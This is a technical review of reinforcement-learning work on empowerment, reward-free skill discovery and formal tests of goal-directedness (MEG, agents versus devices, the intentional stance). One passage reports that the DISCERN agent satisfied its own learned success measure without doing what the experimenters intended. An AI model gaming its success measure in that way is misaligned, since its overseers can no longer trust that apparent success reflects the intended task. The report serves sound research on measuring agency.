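In the middle of a room in the grid world, an agent that picks among its four moves at random has a realised empowerment of log 4, because each move leads to a different square. In a corner it has only 1.04, because two of the moves have the same effect. An agent that always follows one fixed shortest path to its destination has a realised empowerment of zero everywhere, the same as an agent that never moves. The path-following agent's actions are completely predictable from the state, so the next state gives no further information about them.

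Eysenbach and colleagues point out that DIAYN maximises a kind of empowerment if we treat the choice of skill as a single large action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a difference in emphasis, with empowerment favouring predictable consequences and DIAYN favouring states that distinguish skills.

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, tested whether scores like these can stand in for a task reward when judging agents. They used three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and a tree-chopping task in Minecraft. Their seven agents were:

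- an agent that did nothing
- an agent that acted at random
- PPO, a standard algorithm, trained on the task reward
- ICM and RND, two curiosity methods, each trained once with the task reward and once without

Each agent played 100 million frames of each Atari game. Five of the agents also played 12 million frames of Minecraft, making 26 agent-environment pairs. Matusch and colleagues shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness so they could count how often each image and each transition occurred. From the counts they calculated realised empowerment, *input entropy* (how evenly the agent spread its time over different images) and *information gain* (how much its experience revealed about the rules of the environment). They also measured similarity to human players as the number of images both the agent and the humans had seen, divided by the number either had seen.

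| Score | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Input entropy, information gain and empowerment all correlated more strongly with human similarity than with task reward. Task reward had a correlation of 0.67 with human similarity, which input entropy and information gain exceeded and empowerment roughly matched. The термin "human similarity" overstates the resemblance, since even the best agent shared only 3.5% of images with the humans in Breakout and 1.2% in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent that did nothing had the lowest or joint lowest score on almost everything, which probably strengthens the correlations. Within a single environment there were at most seven agents, too few for significant results.

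The individual scores give reason not to treat empowerment as a sign of purpose. In Breakout, the random agent had the highest empowerment, 0.404, because almost every action moves the paddle. ICM with the task reward earned about 18 times as much reward but had an empowerment of only 0.355. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with by far the highest reward had an empowerment of 0.137, barely above the random agent's 0.133. Input entropy can also mislead, since the random agent had the highest value in Minecraft, where just turning the camera produces new images.

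The 2025 comparison by Kayal and colleagues includes some of the same methods, such as ICM, but it measures coverage, return and policy randomness, so it doesn't retest empowerment or information gain.

### Sending the agent to a chosen goal

A more direct way to test control is to pick a destination and see whether the agent gets there. METRA can do this without further training, because its map indicates which skill to use. For a goal g and current state s, the skill is

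z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖,

the direction from the agent to the goal on the map. If the agent is at (2, 1) and the goal is at (5, 5), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the skill is (0.6, 0.8). If the skills are separate labels, the agent uses the one whose coordinate has the largest difference. With DIAYN, researchers instead pick the skill that the classifier considers most likely in the goal state.

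METRA's formula keeps the direction to the goal but discards the distance, so nothing in the skill tells the agent when to stop. This is why the choice of score matters. Suppose a robot moves one unit per step towards a goal 50 units away, the episode lasts 200 steps, and anywhere within 3 units counts as being at the goal:

| Behaviour | Reaches the goal at some point | Final distance from the goal | Share of time at the goal |
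|---|---|---|---|
| Runs through the goal and carries on | Yes | 150 | 3.5% |
| Stops at the goal | Yes | 0 | 77% |
| Stops 4 units short | No | 4 | 0% |

Park and colleagues scored their walking robots by final distance. Zheng and colleagues used the share of time an agent spends at its goal, because an agent can reach the goal and then overshoot it. This share also depends on how far away the goal is, and even a perfect agent can't score 100% because it takes time to get there.

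Choosing the skill again at every step should help with overshooting, because the direction reverses once the agent has passed the goal. Zhang and colleagues tested this in two large mazes, one with a simple body and one with an ant robot. They also tested their own method, RSD, in which z stands for a point on the map and the agent earns reward for getting closer to it.

| Method | Simple maze: success | Simple maze: final distance | Ant maze: success | Ant maze: final distance |
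|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 13% | 4.2 | 4% | 23.7 |
| LSD | 30% | 2.8 | 36% | 8.1 |
| METRA, skill fixed at the start | 33% | 3.3 | 45% | 9.9 |
| METRA, skill chosen at every step | 78% | 0.7 | 44% | 6.8 |
| RSD | 81% | 0.5 | 51% | 6.4 |

In the ant maze, choosing the skill again at every step brought METRA's agents closer to their goals on average but did not increase the number of goals they reached. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents in this maze are more likely to face unfamiliar goals and set off in the wrong direction.

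Other agents learn to reach goals from the outset. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, introduced one called DISCERN. Its goals are images from its own past experience, and nobody supplies a reward for reaching them. Training works as follows:

1. The program draws a goal image at random from a store of earlier observations, which it keeps updating.
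2. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps and receives a reward only at the end.
3. A second network sees the final image and guesses which of several stored images was the goal. It learns to place final images close to their own goals and far from the decoys.
4. The reward is the similarity between the final image and the goal according to this network, with negative values set to zero.
5. In some episodes, the program replaces the goal with an image from near the end of the run and counts the run as a success, so that the agent can also learn from its failures.

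This training maximises a bound on the mutual information between the goal and the final state, so goals serve the same role as skills in DIAYN. It also encourages the agent to ignore what it can't affect. In Seaquest, DISCERN matched the submarine's position in the goal image and ignored the fish. Agents rewarded for pixel similarity, or according to two other learned measures, didn't reliably reach goals in either Atari game.

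Warde-Farley and colleagues counted a goal as reached if every variable the agent could control differed from its target value by no more than 10% of the variable's range. With two variables, an agent that finished at a uniformly random position would succeed at most 4% of the time. On simulated control tasks, they used 100 fixed goals with 20 attempts at each, but they produced most of these goals by running random actions for 25 steps. Some goals may therefore have been close enough to the start for an aimless agent to reach.

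On a task with a pole hinged to a cart, DISCERN learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. When a robot arm had to handle a ball, no method reached a meaningful share of the goals. In a three-dimensional maze, DISCERN matched the height of the horizon and the position of the walls in the goal image without going to where the image was taken. An agent that learns its own measure of success can therefore do well on that measure without doing what the experimenter intended.

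### Why commanded goals are stronger evidence

Success on commanded goals is stronger evidence of control than distance or coverage, because an agent can't achieve it consistently while ignoring the command. An agent that always goes to one of four corners at random has excellent coverage, but it reaches the corner the experimenter names only a quarter of the time. Its chance of succeeding twenty times in a row is less than one in a trillion. Holding a steady course doesn't improve these odds, because the agent chooses the course without using the command.

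The experimenter should choose goals in several directions and at several distances before seeing where the agent goes. If passing through a goal counts as success, an agent that sweeps the whole floor would reach every goal even if it ignored the command. The experimenter can check for this by giving the agent the command for one goal and scoring it on another. If the success rate stays the same, the command made no difference.

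Commanded goals also put a number on control without a trained classifier. Suppose the experimenter draws from N equally likely goals that don't overlap, and the agent finishes at the right one with probability p. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, implies that the mutual information between the command and the final state is at least

log N + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) − (1 − p) log(N − 1).

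With 100 goals and 90% success, the score is about 3.8, the same as for an agent that can choose perfectly among 45 destinations. Unlike in the posture example, the score can't come from trivial differences, because the experimenter decides which differences count.

That strength is also the main limitation, because the experimenter chooses the goal and success therefore doesn't show that the agent has any goals of its own. A radio-controlled car with a good driver would also reach every destination, but the purposes would be the driver's. DISCERN at least trains on goal images from its own experience, but they are picked at random.

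In METRA, the policy receives only a direction, never the goal itself. If the skill stays fixed, an agent that gets knocked off course will keep following that direction and may miss the goal. Choosing the skill again at every step can correct the error, but the correction comes from a formula that the researchers apply to the map. The agent is then adjusting its own behaviour only if we count the formula as part of the agent.

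## Testing behaviour for pursuit of an outcome

An agent may reach an outcome out of habit, or because researchers used a formula to keep directing it towards that outcome. To test whether the agent is pursuing the outcome, researchers can check how well the outcome predicts its individual moves. They can also change the agent's circumstances and see whether it still reaches the outcome.

### Agents and devices

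Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of the same trajectory. A "device" reacts to its immediate surroundings by fixed rules, while an "agent" picks whichever move best serves a goal. They give each description a prior probability of one half and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

The equal priors cancel, so the answer depends only on how well each description predicts the moves.

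The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and on what is in the square ahead, which can be a wall, nothing or one of the balloons. This gives 24 situations, and in each one the prior is uniform over all ways of dividing probability among the four moves. An agent heads for one of the balloons, and each balloon has a prior probability of one quarter of being its goal. The agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, with a uniform prior on ε from 0 to 1.

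Orseau and colleagues made a marker follow various paths and calculated how probable each path was under both descriptions. The table gives the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
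| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Straight ahead, turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Small differences matter on this scale. The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon makes the agent description more than 900 times as probable as the device description. The roundabout path to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because few paths reach that balloon. For the path that changes balloons, Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. If the agent has to keep one goal throughout, the figure for the agent description rises to 92.1 and the device description becomes more probable.

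The test has no option for "neither", so a high probability can mean only that the other description was worse. For the random path, Bayes' rule gives the device description a probability of 92%, but guessing all four moves with equal probability would have scored 138.6, better than either description.

A new calculation shows that a walker that simply holds its course can be mistaken for an agent if a balloon happens to be ahead of it. The walker should count as a device, since "repeat the last move unless there is a wall" describes it completely. Suppose it is already facing right and takes 20 steps to the right across open floor, towards a balloon farther along the same line. This path has a probability of 1 in 1,771 under the device description, which starts with no preference for repeating moves, and 1 in 84 under the agent description. The walker therefore counts as an agent with a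 probability of about 95%. Moving the balloon would expose the mistake, because the walker would go straight on.

A purely reactive system can also qualify as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the neural network that proposes moves in the go program AlphaGo, which plays well without looking ahead. Fully describing how it reacts would take a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot of its behaviour. Being an agent in this sense doesn't require an internal representation of the goal.

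### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures the degree to which an agent is goal-directed, instead of choosing between two descriptions. Its score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better than chance a utility function predicts the agent's actions. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

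A utility function alone doesn't predict how often an agent will make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence, and for each level they use the most random policy that achieves it. In a Markov decision process, these policies have the form

π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including a bonus for acting randomly later on. The number β stands for the agent's rationality. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. The score is

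MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k))],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, k is the number of available actions, and E is the average over what the agent actually does.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which gives the correct move a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

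When the utility function is known, the algorithm for longer tasks is:

1. Start with some value of β.
2. Work backwards from the last step to calculate Q, and from it the policy π_β.
3. Compare the average utility of the real agent with that of π_β.
4. Raise β if the real agent does better, and lower it if it does worse.
5. Repeat until the two agree, then calculate the score.

This finds the best β because the quality of the prediction has only one peak. For a perfect agent, β rises without limit, but the score approaches a finite value.

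The score is zero for a uniformly random agent and for any agent that can't affect the utility. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because half the β gives the same policy. However, the maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable. Because β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such agents a negative score instead.

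One test of the measure used CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid where the agent has to get from one top corner to the other. The squares in between are a cliff, and wind sometimes blows the agent towards it. The test made the goal easier by extending it from one square to four, and scored the best policy for each version. Each policy got two scores. One used the true utility function, and the other came from training a small neural network to find a utility function that predicted the policy well.

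| Squares in the goal | Score with the true utility | Score with a learned utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Easier goals mostly gave lower scores with the true utility, though the last row goes slightly the other way. When many policies do well at a goal, success is weaker evidence that a given policy is pursuing it. Scores with the learned utility stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so its moves were easier to predict from a narrower goal than from the one it was optimising.

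An agent that took a random action 10% of the time scored only 2.4 with the true utility, but 26.1 with a learned utility. The cliff probably explains much of the drop. A few random steps over the edge greatly reduce the agent's average utility, and the model can match that average only if it makes mistakes everywhere. A low score can therefore mean that the agent makes a different kind of mistake from the one the model assumes.

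### A two-step walk

Going far is an easy goal in open space because many end points satisfy it. The following example comes from neither paper. A walker starts at 0 on a line and takes two steps of one square each, left or right. It flips a coin to choose the first step and then repeats that step, so it finishes at −2 or 2.

If the utility is the final distance from the start, the model predicts the first step no better than chance, because the walker could go either way. At the second step, continuing outwards gives a distance of 2 and turning back gives 0. With a large β, the model predicts this step with near certainty, so the walker scores log 2. If the utility is instead the final position, with higher values farther right, the model has to favour the same direction at both steps. The walker goes right only half the time, so the best β is 0 and the score is 0.

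We can't tell from these walks whether the walker was trying to get far away, with no preference for the right, or was just keeping to a direction it had picked at random. A walker that seeks distance would also flip a coin first, since both directions are equally good, and then continue outwards. The two policies are identical at every point the walkers can reach, so any score based on these walks must be the same for both. More steps don't help, because a walker that picks a direction once and keeps it for 1,000 steps scores 999 log 2 for distance, out of a possible 1,000 log 2.

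We can now put both walkers at position 1, one step from the start, as if they had just arrived from position 2, and give them one more step. The persistent walker repeats its move to the left and finishes at 0, while the distance seeker turns back and finishes at 2. Neither could have been in this situation during the original walk, which is why we couldn't tell them apart from that walk.

The measure can distinguish the two agents if we score both situations together, with equal weight and the same β. The distance seeker still scores log 2, because it always moves outwards when that matters. The persistent walker moves outwards in one situation and inwards in the other, so its score falls to 0. Scoring the new situation alone wouldn't be enough, because a negative β would predict the persistent walker's move perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying their measure to changed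 situations but leave this for future work.

### Changing the circumstances

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They object that the test of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake a lucky accident for an agent. For example, a rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

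One example is a mouse on ice, with cheese on its right 90% of the time and on its left otherwise. The mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time, so choosing right gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If researchers change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, it should choose left, which now gives it the same 70% chance. A mouse that switches is responding to the outcomes of its choices rather than just repeating a movement.

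The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, so Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change to a single episode, which the mouse may be unable to anticipate, from a "mechanism intervention", which lasts for many episodes and gives the mouse time to learn. Their algorithm varies one part of the system at a time and records which other parts respond. It identifies agents correctly under strong assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and that researchers can make every change the algorithm needs.

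MacDermott and colleagues object that this approach gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label which variables count as mechanisms. Whether a system contains an agent can therefore depend on whether its variables have those labels.

The practical tests are simpler for a skill-discovery agent. Suppose an agent in the four-room grid has learned to go from the bottom-left corner to the top-right corner through the bottom-right room. The table shows what to expect if the agent is replaying its usual moves, trying to get far from its start, measured in moves, or heading for the top-right corner. These predictions are for an agent that has enough time and can cope with the change.

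| Change | Replays its moves | Seeks distance | Heads for the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start it in the top-left corner | Runs into walls | Goes to the bottom-right corner | Goes to the top-right corner |
| Block the doorway between the two bottom rooms | Pushes against the block | Goes to the bottom-right corner, now 26 moves away | Goes round to the top-right corner, still 20 moves away |
| Push it a few squares sideways | Misses the doorway | Corrects its course | Corrects its course |
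| Swap the "left" and "right" actions | Goes the wrong way | Adapts after noticing | Adapts after noticing |

Pushing the agent or swapping its actions can show that it isn't just replaying a fixed sequence of moves. Telling whether it is trying to get far from its start or to reach the corner requires a different change, such as moving the start or blocking the doorway. It therefore helps to work out in advance where each explanation predicts the agent will go, and to choose changes for which the predictions differ.

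A failed test is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been pursuing the outcome but unable to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this by first testing what an agent can do, then changing its grid in ways that keep the task equally difficult. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities, which would score 1 on a scale where 0 is chance performance. In the four rooms, researchers could command each part of the detour to check whether the agent can walk it. If it can but never takes the detour by itself, inability is a poor explanation. Inability may, however, explain why METRA's Quadruped rarely reached its goals from random starts, since it had always trained from the same position.

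### Tests on agents trained without rewards

Few skill-discovery studies have used such tests to look for goal pursuit, but several have run them for other reasons.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), which introduced VIC, trained agents in grids where a random push followed every step. One agent could see where it was throughout, while another had to act without seeing the effects of the pushes. The paper estimated how many different states each agent could reliably reach. In a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms and 25 moves, the estimate was 45.9 states for the agent that could see and 4.7 for the one that couldn't. In a nine-by-nine version with nine moves, the estimates were 8.4 and 2.4.

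The larger gap is good evidence that the agent corrected its course. The evidence is indirect, since the number of states doesn't show what happened after any particular push, and the agent had practised with pushes during training. Correction also had limits, as the agent reached fewer states with pushes than the roughly 403 that the same method reached without them in the larger grid. The training method may explain some of that loss, because *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that the method's intrinsic reward is biased in environments with random effects and can lead to worse solutions.

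In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave an agent controlling a simulated robot arm one goal, such as a block in a particular bin, and no rewards. The agent learned to estimate how likely each action was to lead to a given future state, and chose actions that made the goal more likely. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts on any of the arm's tasks, but the agent first put the block in the bin after about 9,300 attempts. Along the way, it learned to move the arm's hand, then to push the block, and then to pick it up.

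The agent still performed well when Liu and colleagues moved the object at the start of an attempt, and somewhat less well when they moved it partway through. Some trained agents also changed their method depending on where the block began. Goal pursuit requires reaching the same outcome by different means, and this behaviour comes close to that. However, the researchers had chosen the goal and trained the agent to reach it.

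In this experiment, the agent moved the object to more and more new positions early in training, but this coverage levelled off once the agent could reach the goal reliably. Coverage grew fastest while the agent was still bad at reaching the goal, so a rising coverage score here indicated exploration more than successful pursuit.

**Changes to walls and wind.** In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from recorded movements without rewards and can later pursue a task without further training. They moved doorways and walls in a four-room grid, and changed the wind direction for an ant robot that had to run forwards. In their own methods, BFB and RFB, they first use a short stretch of random movement in the new environment to estimate how it behaves. The table shows scores in environments the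 agents had not trained in.

| Method | Four rooms | Ant in wind |
|---|---|---|
| FB, the standard method they built on | 0.15 | 250 |
| LAP, based on eigenvectors like those in the four-room example | 0.10 | 290 |
| HILP, based on temporal distance | 0.20 | 410 |
| FB with a label for each training environment | 0.10 | 50 |
| BFB | 0.40 | 550 |
| RFB | 0.61 | 640 |

HILP tended to head in an average direction and ignore obstacles, much like an agent that holds its course. The labelled version scored 0.90 and 780 in the environments it had trained in, the best results there, but failed almost completely in new ones. An agent can therefore pass every test with familiar changes because it has learned a separate response to each, so tests for goal pursuit need changes that the agent has never encountered.

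BFB and RFB adapted to a new environment without further training, but they needed about 100 steps of experience in it and did poorly with less. This fits Kenton and colleagues' point about giving an agent the chance to notice a change.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained robots with a task reward and added the DIAYN reward only when a skill was already doing the task well. This produced a set of skills that did the same task in different ways. They then tested the robots by adding an obstacle, applying a force to a joint or disabling some motors. The robot tried each skill once and kept whichever earned the most reward. The set coped with many of these changes, but no single skill had to adapt. Whether this counts as goal pursuit depends on whether the selection step is part of the agent. That step also relied on a task reward, which a reward-free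 agent doesn't have.

Most skill-discovery policies stop learning after training. Kenton and colleagues say that such a policy generally isn't an agent by their definition, because it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. They say the training process is an agent, because training again in the changed environment would produce a different policy. Similarly, they say a thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. By this definition, much of the purpose in a METRA skill belongs to the training that produced it. BFB and RFB are partial exceptions, because they can adjust to some new environments after training.

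### Agents that seek food as a means

An agent can pass all these tests for an outcome that it doesn't pursue for its own sake. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, describe agents that maximise the variety of their future paths. They have no reward for food, survival or reaching any particular place. Such an agent maximises the expected value of

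Σ γᵗ [H(action) + w H(next state)].

The first entropy is high when the agent chooses freely among many actions, and the second is high when the outcome of an action is unpredictable. The weight w sets how much the second entropy counts, and is zero in many of the experiments.

In one experiment, the agent lives in a grid with four rooms and food in one corner of each. It has nine actions, including staying still, and loses a unit of energy at every step. When its energy runs out, it can no longer act, so its action entropy stays at zero. Eating is therefore worthwhile even without a reward. With γ = 0.99, choosing uniformly among the nine actions forever would yield a total discounted entropy of log 9 / 0.01, or about 220. An agent with enough energy for five steps could spend them moving at random, for a total of about 11. If it walks straight to food instead, it gains no entropy during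 those five steps but can gain up to about 209 afterwards.

As expected, the agent wandered through all four rooms when it had plenty of energy and went to food with little or no randomness when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one food source, while a random walker died before seeing much of the grid. A simulated four-legged robot trained in the same way also went directly to food, then wandered off in various directions after eating.

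A hungry agent of this kind would probably pass the tests for pursuing food, even though food is not part of its objective. If researchers moved the food or blocked the usual route, the agent would have good reason to find another way to reach it, provided it knew about the change. Its MEG score for food would also be high while its energy was low, and much lower after it had eaten.

Kenton and colleagues tell a means from an end in the mouse example by disconnecting the mouse's position from its chance of getting cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The same test works here if the food stops restoring energy and the agent is allowed to learn this. The path-variety agent should stop seeking out the food, which now has no more effect than any other square, while an agent rewarded for eating should keep going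 back to it.

It is harder to tell whether an agent is pursuing variety or survival. Suppose a dead agent still had nine actions, none of which did anything, so that dying no longer reduced its choice of actions, and suppose it also received a reward of log 9 for every step it stayed alive. With w = 0, each step is worth log 9 more than in the original setup, whether the agent is alive or dead, so the best policy doesn't change. The same behaviour therefore results from maximising variety alone, or from valuing survival and otherwise acting as randomly as possible. MEG assumes this kind of randomness in its predictions. In a version with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, "time alive" would predict the agent's behaviour as well as any description could.

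Varied behaviour can also be mistaken for a sign of goal pursuit. In another grid, a predator chased the agent and often stood between it and the food. The agent led the predator around an obstacle and then reached the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. An agent rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. Reaching the same outcome by different routes usually suggests that the outcome matters more to the agent than the route, but this agent also gained from varying its route.

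### Choosing variables and paying for the test

All of these results depend on which variables the researchers choose. If they recorded the path-variety agent's position but not its energy, they would see it sometimes go straight to food and sometimes ignore it, for no apparent reason. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility can depend on the policy's own actions, because some utility function will reward exactly those actions. The score also depends on how the goal is stated. In the two-step walk, the persistent walker scored 0 when positions farther right had higher utility, but it scores about 0.14 if the utility is 1 for finishing anywhere to the right of the start and 0 otherwise. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively at all.

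The agents-and-devices test has a similar problem with its list of devices. If the list included every possible program, some would plan how to reach goals, so calling something a device would rule out little. The test can distinguish the agent description from the device description in the balloon world partly because its devices are so simple.

To calculate MEG, researchers need recordings of the agent and must also run other policies in the same environment to find out what an agent with a given utility would have done. This is easy in a simulator but may be impossible with an animal or a robot in someone's home. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because each new value of β requires working through the states again. CliffWorld has only 40 squares, and MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, but Ant's 29 continuous variables would require approximations.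 If the utility function is also unknown, the search for it may miss the best one. This seems to have happened even in CliffWorld, where the learned score for the one-square goal was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the true utility.

The score also depends on which situations the agent gets into. Two policies may choose the same action in almost every state but differ in their first move, which takes them to different parts of the environment and can give them very different scores. To compare two agents, a researcher should therefore start both from the same wide range of states, including some that neither would reach on its own.

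## What behaviour can show about intention

The argument from a high distance or coverage score to a claim about intention has four steps:

1. The agent reaches distant or varied states.
2. An aimless agent in the same environment would not.
3. So the agent acts with purpose.
4. So it has intentions.

Step 1 is a measurement. Step 2 is only as good as the baseline, because an agent that beats uniformly random moves may just be holding its course. Suppose an agent heading for a distant place and an agent holding its course each have a 90% chance of finishing at least 300 states away, while an agent moving at random has a 0.1% chance. By Bayes' rule, a finish at least that far away multiplies the odds of "heading somewhere" against "moving at random" by 900, but doesn't change the odds of "heading somewhere" against "holding its course".

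Step 3 depends on what "purpose" means. If it means commitment to a behaviour, as it did for Machado and Bowling, step 4 fails, because an agent can repeat an action without any idea of where it leads. If it means pursuing an outcome, step 4 is more plausible, but step 3 needs tests of goal pursuit, because the agent may have reached those states without pursuing them. The argument looks sound only if "purpose" means commitment in step 3 and pursuing an outcome in step 4.

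Even if an agent passes such tests, whether it has intentions depends on what an intention is.

### Ascribing goals in order to predict

MacDermott and colleagues summarise the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. We could instead predict behaviour from the system's parts and the laws of physics (the physical stance), or from what its makers built it to do (the design stance). On Dennett's view, ascribing a goal to a system needs no confirmation from hidden facts inside it.

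Even by this generous standard, the distance an agent travels isn't enough to show intention. If an agent keeps moving in the same direction around an open ring, we can predict every step after the first by assuming that it repeats its last move. Assuming that it wants to get far away doesn't improve the prediction. That second assumption becomes useful only where the two lead to different predictions, for example if the agent turns at a wall and finds the doorway.

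McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) try to make Dennett's idea precise in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They ask when a system behaves *as if* it were an agent, setting aside the dispute over whether things like thermostats and guided torpedoes really are agents. They describe the system only by how its outputs depend on earlier inputs. An observer then imagines a world that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system can't see. If no other behaviour would give a better chance of at least one success in that world, the observer may treat the system as a rational agent that believes it is in that world and wants that success.

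Every system passes this test for a world in which success never comes, since all behaviour is then equally good. McGregor and colleagues also prove the less trivial result that for every deterministic system, there is some imagined world in which its behaviour is the *only* best one. For an agent that always presses "up", one such world is one where each press of "up" has a 50% chance of bringing success and any other action ends all further chances. Pressing "up" forever succeeds there with probability 1, while pressing something else on the third move lowers the probability to 75%. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if it believed in that world and wanted to succeed there.

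A trained skill and an untrained network are both deterministic when their randomness is switched off, so both have a goal in this sense. Requiring the ascribed beliefs to change sensibly with experience doesn't distinguish them either. McGregor and colleagues show that observers can always update those beliefs by a version of Bayes' rule and still find the system's later behaviour optimal.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper containing the proofs, the same researchers question whether it is possible in principle to tell agents from non-agents the way Orseau and colleagues tried to. The theorem is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because it allows the observer to make up the environment as well as the goal. Orseau and colleagues used a known grid and allowed only four goals, one for each balloon. MacDermott and colleagues suggest two other ways to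 avoid trivial goals: leaving the agent's own actions out of the utility function, or penalising complicated utility functions.

Leaving out the actions helps only partly. Suppose an agent in the bottom-left corner of the four rooms presses "left" forever. "Left" and "down" both leave it where it is, so any utility function over squares values them equally. The best-fitting goal is "stay in the corner", which gives each of the two moves a probability of one half. By the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, this scores log 2 per move, half the maximum of log 4. An agent stuck against a wall therefore still looks fairly goal-directed.

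McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't say which descriptions are useful. That is a large gap, because usefulness was Dennett's whole criterion.

### Goals as causes

On the realist view, an intention is an internal state that causes the behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* links this view to belief-desire-intention accounts in philosophy, in which a person's reason for acting is also a cause of the action. On Dennett's view, a reason is only the best explanation someone could give of the action.

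One agent might represent the corner it is heading for, while another looks up the same moves in a table. Dennett's criterion does not distinguish them, since the same predictions work for both, but a realist may attribute an intention only to the first. Behaviour can still give a realist good evidence of intention if a table that produced it would have to be implausibly large.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, take a position between the two. They ask whether a system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs. An observer assigns each internal state a set of probabilities about the world. For the interpretation to hold, Bayes' rule must give the new probabilities whenever an input moves the system to a new state, and the system's actions must be the best available given those beliefs and some goal.

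Interpreting a system's internal states as Bayesian beliefs is stricter than fitting a goal to its behaviour, and it allows for an agent that acts sensibly on false beliefs. But it requires full knowledge of the internal dynamics and excludes any system that only approximates Bayes' rule, which probably rules out most trained networks. It also shows only that an observer can read the states as beliefs, while a realist wants to establish that the system actually has beliefs.

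### The absent cheese and other hard cases

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues against objective measurement using variations on an example of a mouse looking for cheese. Several of these variations challenge MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

If the grid contains no cheese, every way of moving is equally good at getting it, so random wandering can't be distinguished from pursuit. The paper objects that any agent then counts as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero whenever the agent can't affect the utility. The paper concedes this in a footnote, but replies that zero is also the highest possible score in that situation, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are equal, but because none of them provides any evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal.

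A mouse that searches every corner for cheese that isn't there also scores zero for goal-directedness, although most people would say it was looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness, and a researcher could get the evidence by putting some cheese in the grid.

A stone that craves cheese can't move, so its actual behaviour is also its best possible behaviour. With only one available action, however, its maximum score is log 1, which is zero. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* uses a scale from chance performance to the best the agent could do. The stone has no score on this scale because both ends are the same.

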